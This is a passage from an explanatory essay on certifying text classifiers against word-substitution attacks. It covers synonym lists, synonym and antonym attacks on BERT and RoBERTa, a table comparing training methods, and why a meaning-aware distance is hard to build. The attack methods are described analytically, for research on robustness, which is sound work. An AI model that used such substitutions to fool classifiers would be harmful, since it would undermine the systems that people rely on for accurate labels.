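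Measuring edits by effort also doesn't help with the "hates" example. Replacing "likes" with "loves" takes as much effort as replacing it with "hates", but only the change to "loves" should leave the answer unchanged.

### Do synonym lists solve the problem?

A list of permitted synonyms can exclude "hates" while allowing "loves", but the certificate then no longer covers misspellings, insertions or any word missing from the list. The lists also include some words that are not really synonyms.

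*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) examines four widely used substitution methods and finds that a large share of their replacements are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that a dictionary's synonym sets cover several senses of a word. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that when a language model proposes the replacement, the new word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, "hates" fits the gap in "He … cat" as well as "likes" does.

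In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym substitution. Their judgement stayed the same for 85% of the original texts and 71% of the versions already altered by an attack. Some of the changes may be due to inconsistent judgements, but a certificate over such substitutions would still sometimes cover texts that people label differently.

The wording of the question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if their meanings differ. It recommends asking directly whether the change preserves the meaning.

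Excluding "hates" from the certified set does not ensure that the classifier responds to it correctly. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, tested this on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They used two attacks. The synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer when it should not. The antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the model keeps its answer when it should change. These are the results for the language model BERT:

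| Training method | Clean accuracy | Success of synonym attack | Success of antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T, adversarial training | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER, random synonyms | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training with SAFER's random synonyms gave the best protection against synonym attacks and the worst against antonym attacks. With RoBERTa, the antonym attack's success rate rose further, from 55.9% to 67.2%. The choice of synonyms may partly explain this, because Chen and colleagues chose words with similar vectors, and opposites can have similar vectors too. The antonym figures are approximate, since replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the right answer.

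Greater robustness to synonyms did not always make the model worse on antonyms. With BERT, A2T reduced the synonym attack's success without increasing the antonym attack's, but with RoBERTa the antonym attack's success rose by about one percentage point. Balanced training teaches the model to represent a text as close to its synonym version and far from its antonym version. It reduced the success of both attacks but provides no certificate.

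### Could a distance measure meaning?

A distance perfectly aligned with a task would remove the difficulty, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the task. Suppose we had such a distance for sentiment. We could take one positive and one negative review, measure how far a new review is from each, and give it the label of the closer one. By the definition of alignment, this label would always be right, so we would no longer need the classifier.

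Weighting edits by how much they change the meaning could improve edit distance, even if imperfectly. *Text-CRS* already assigns larger distances to distant synonyms than to close ones, and a weighted edit distance could give replacing "likes" with "loves" a small weight and replacing it with "hates" a large one. However, such weights depend only on the two words involved, while meaning also depends on the words around them. Chen and colleagues give the example of replacing "race" with "competition", which is harmless in a sentence about runners but changes the meaning of "the whole race of human kind". A table of word pairs has to give this replacement the same weight in both cases.
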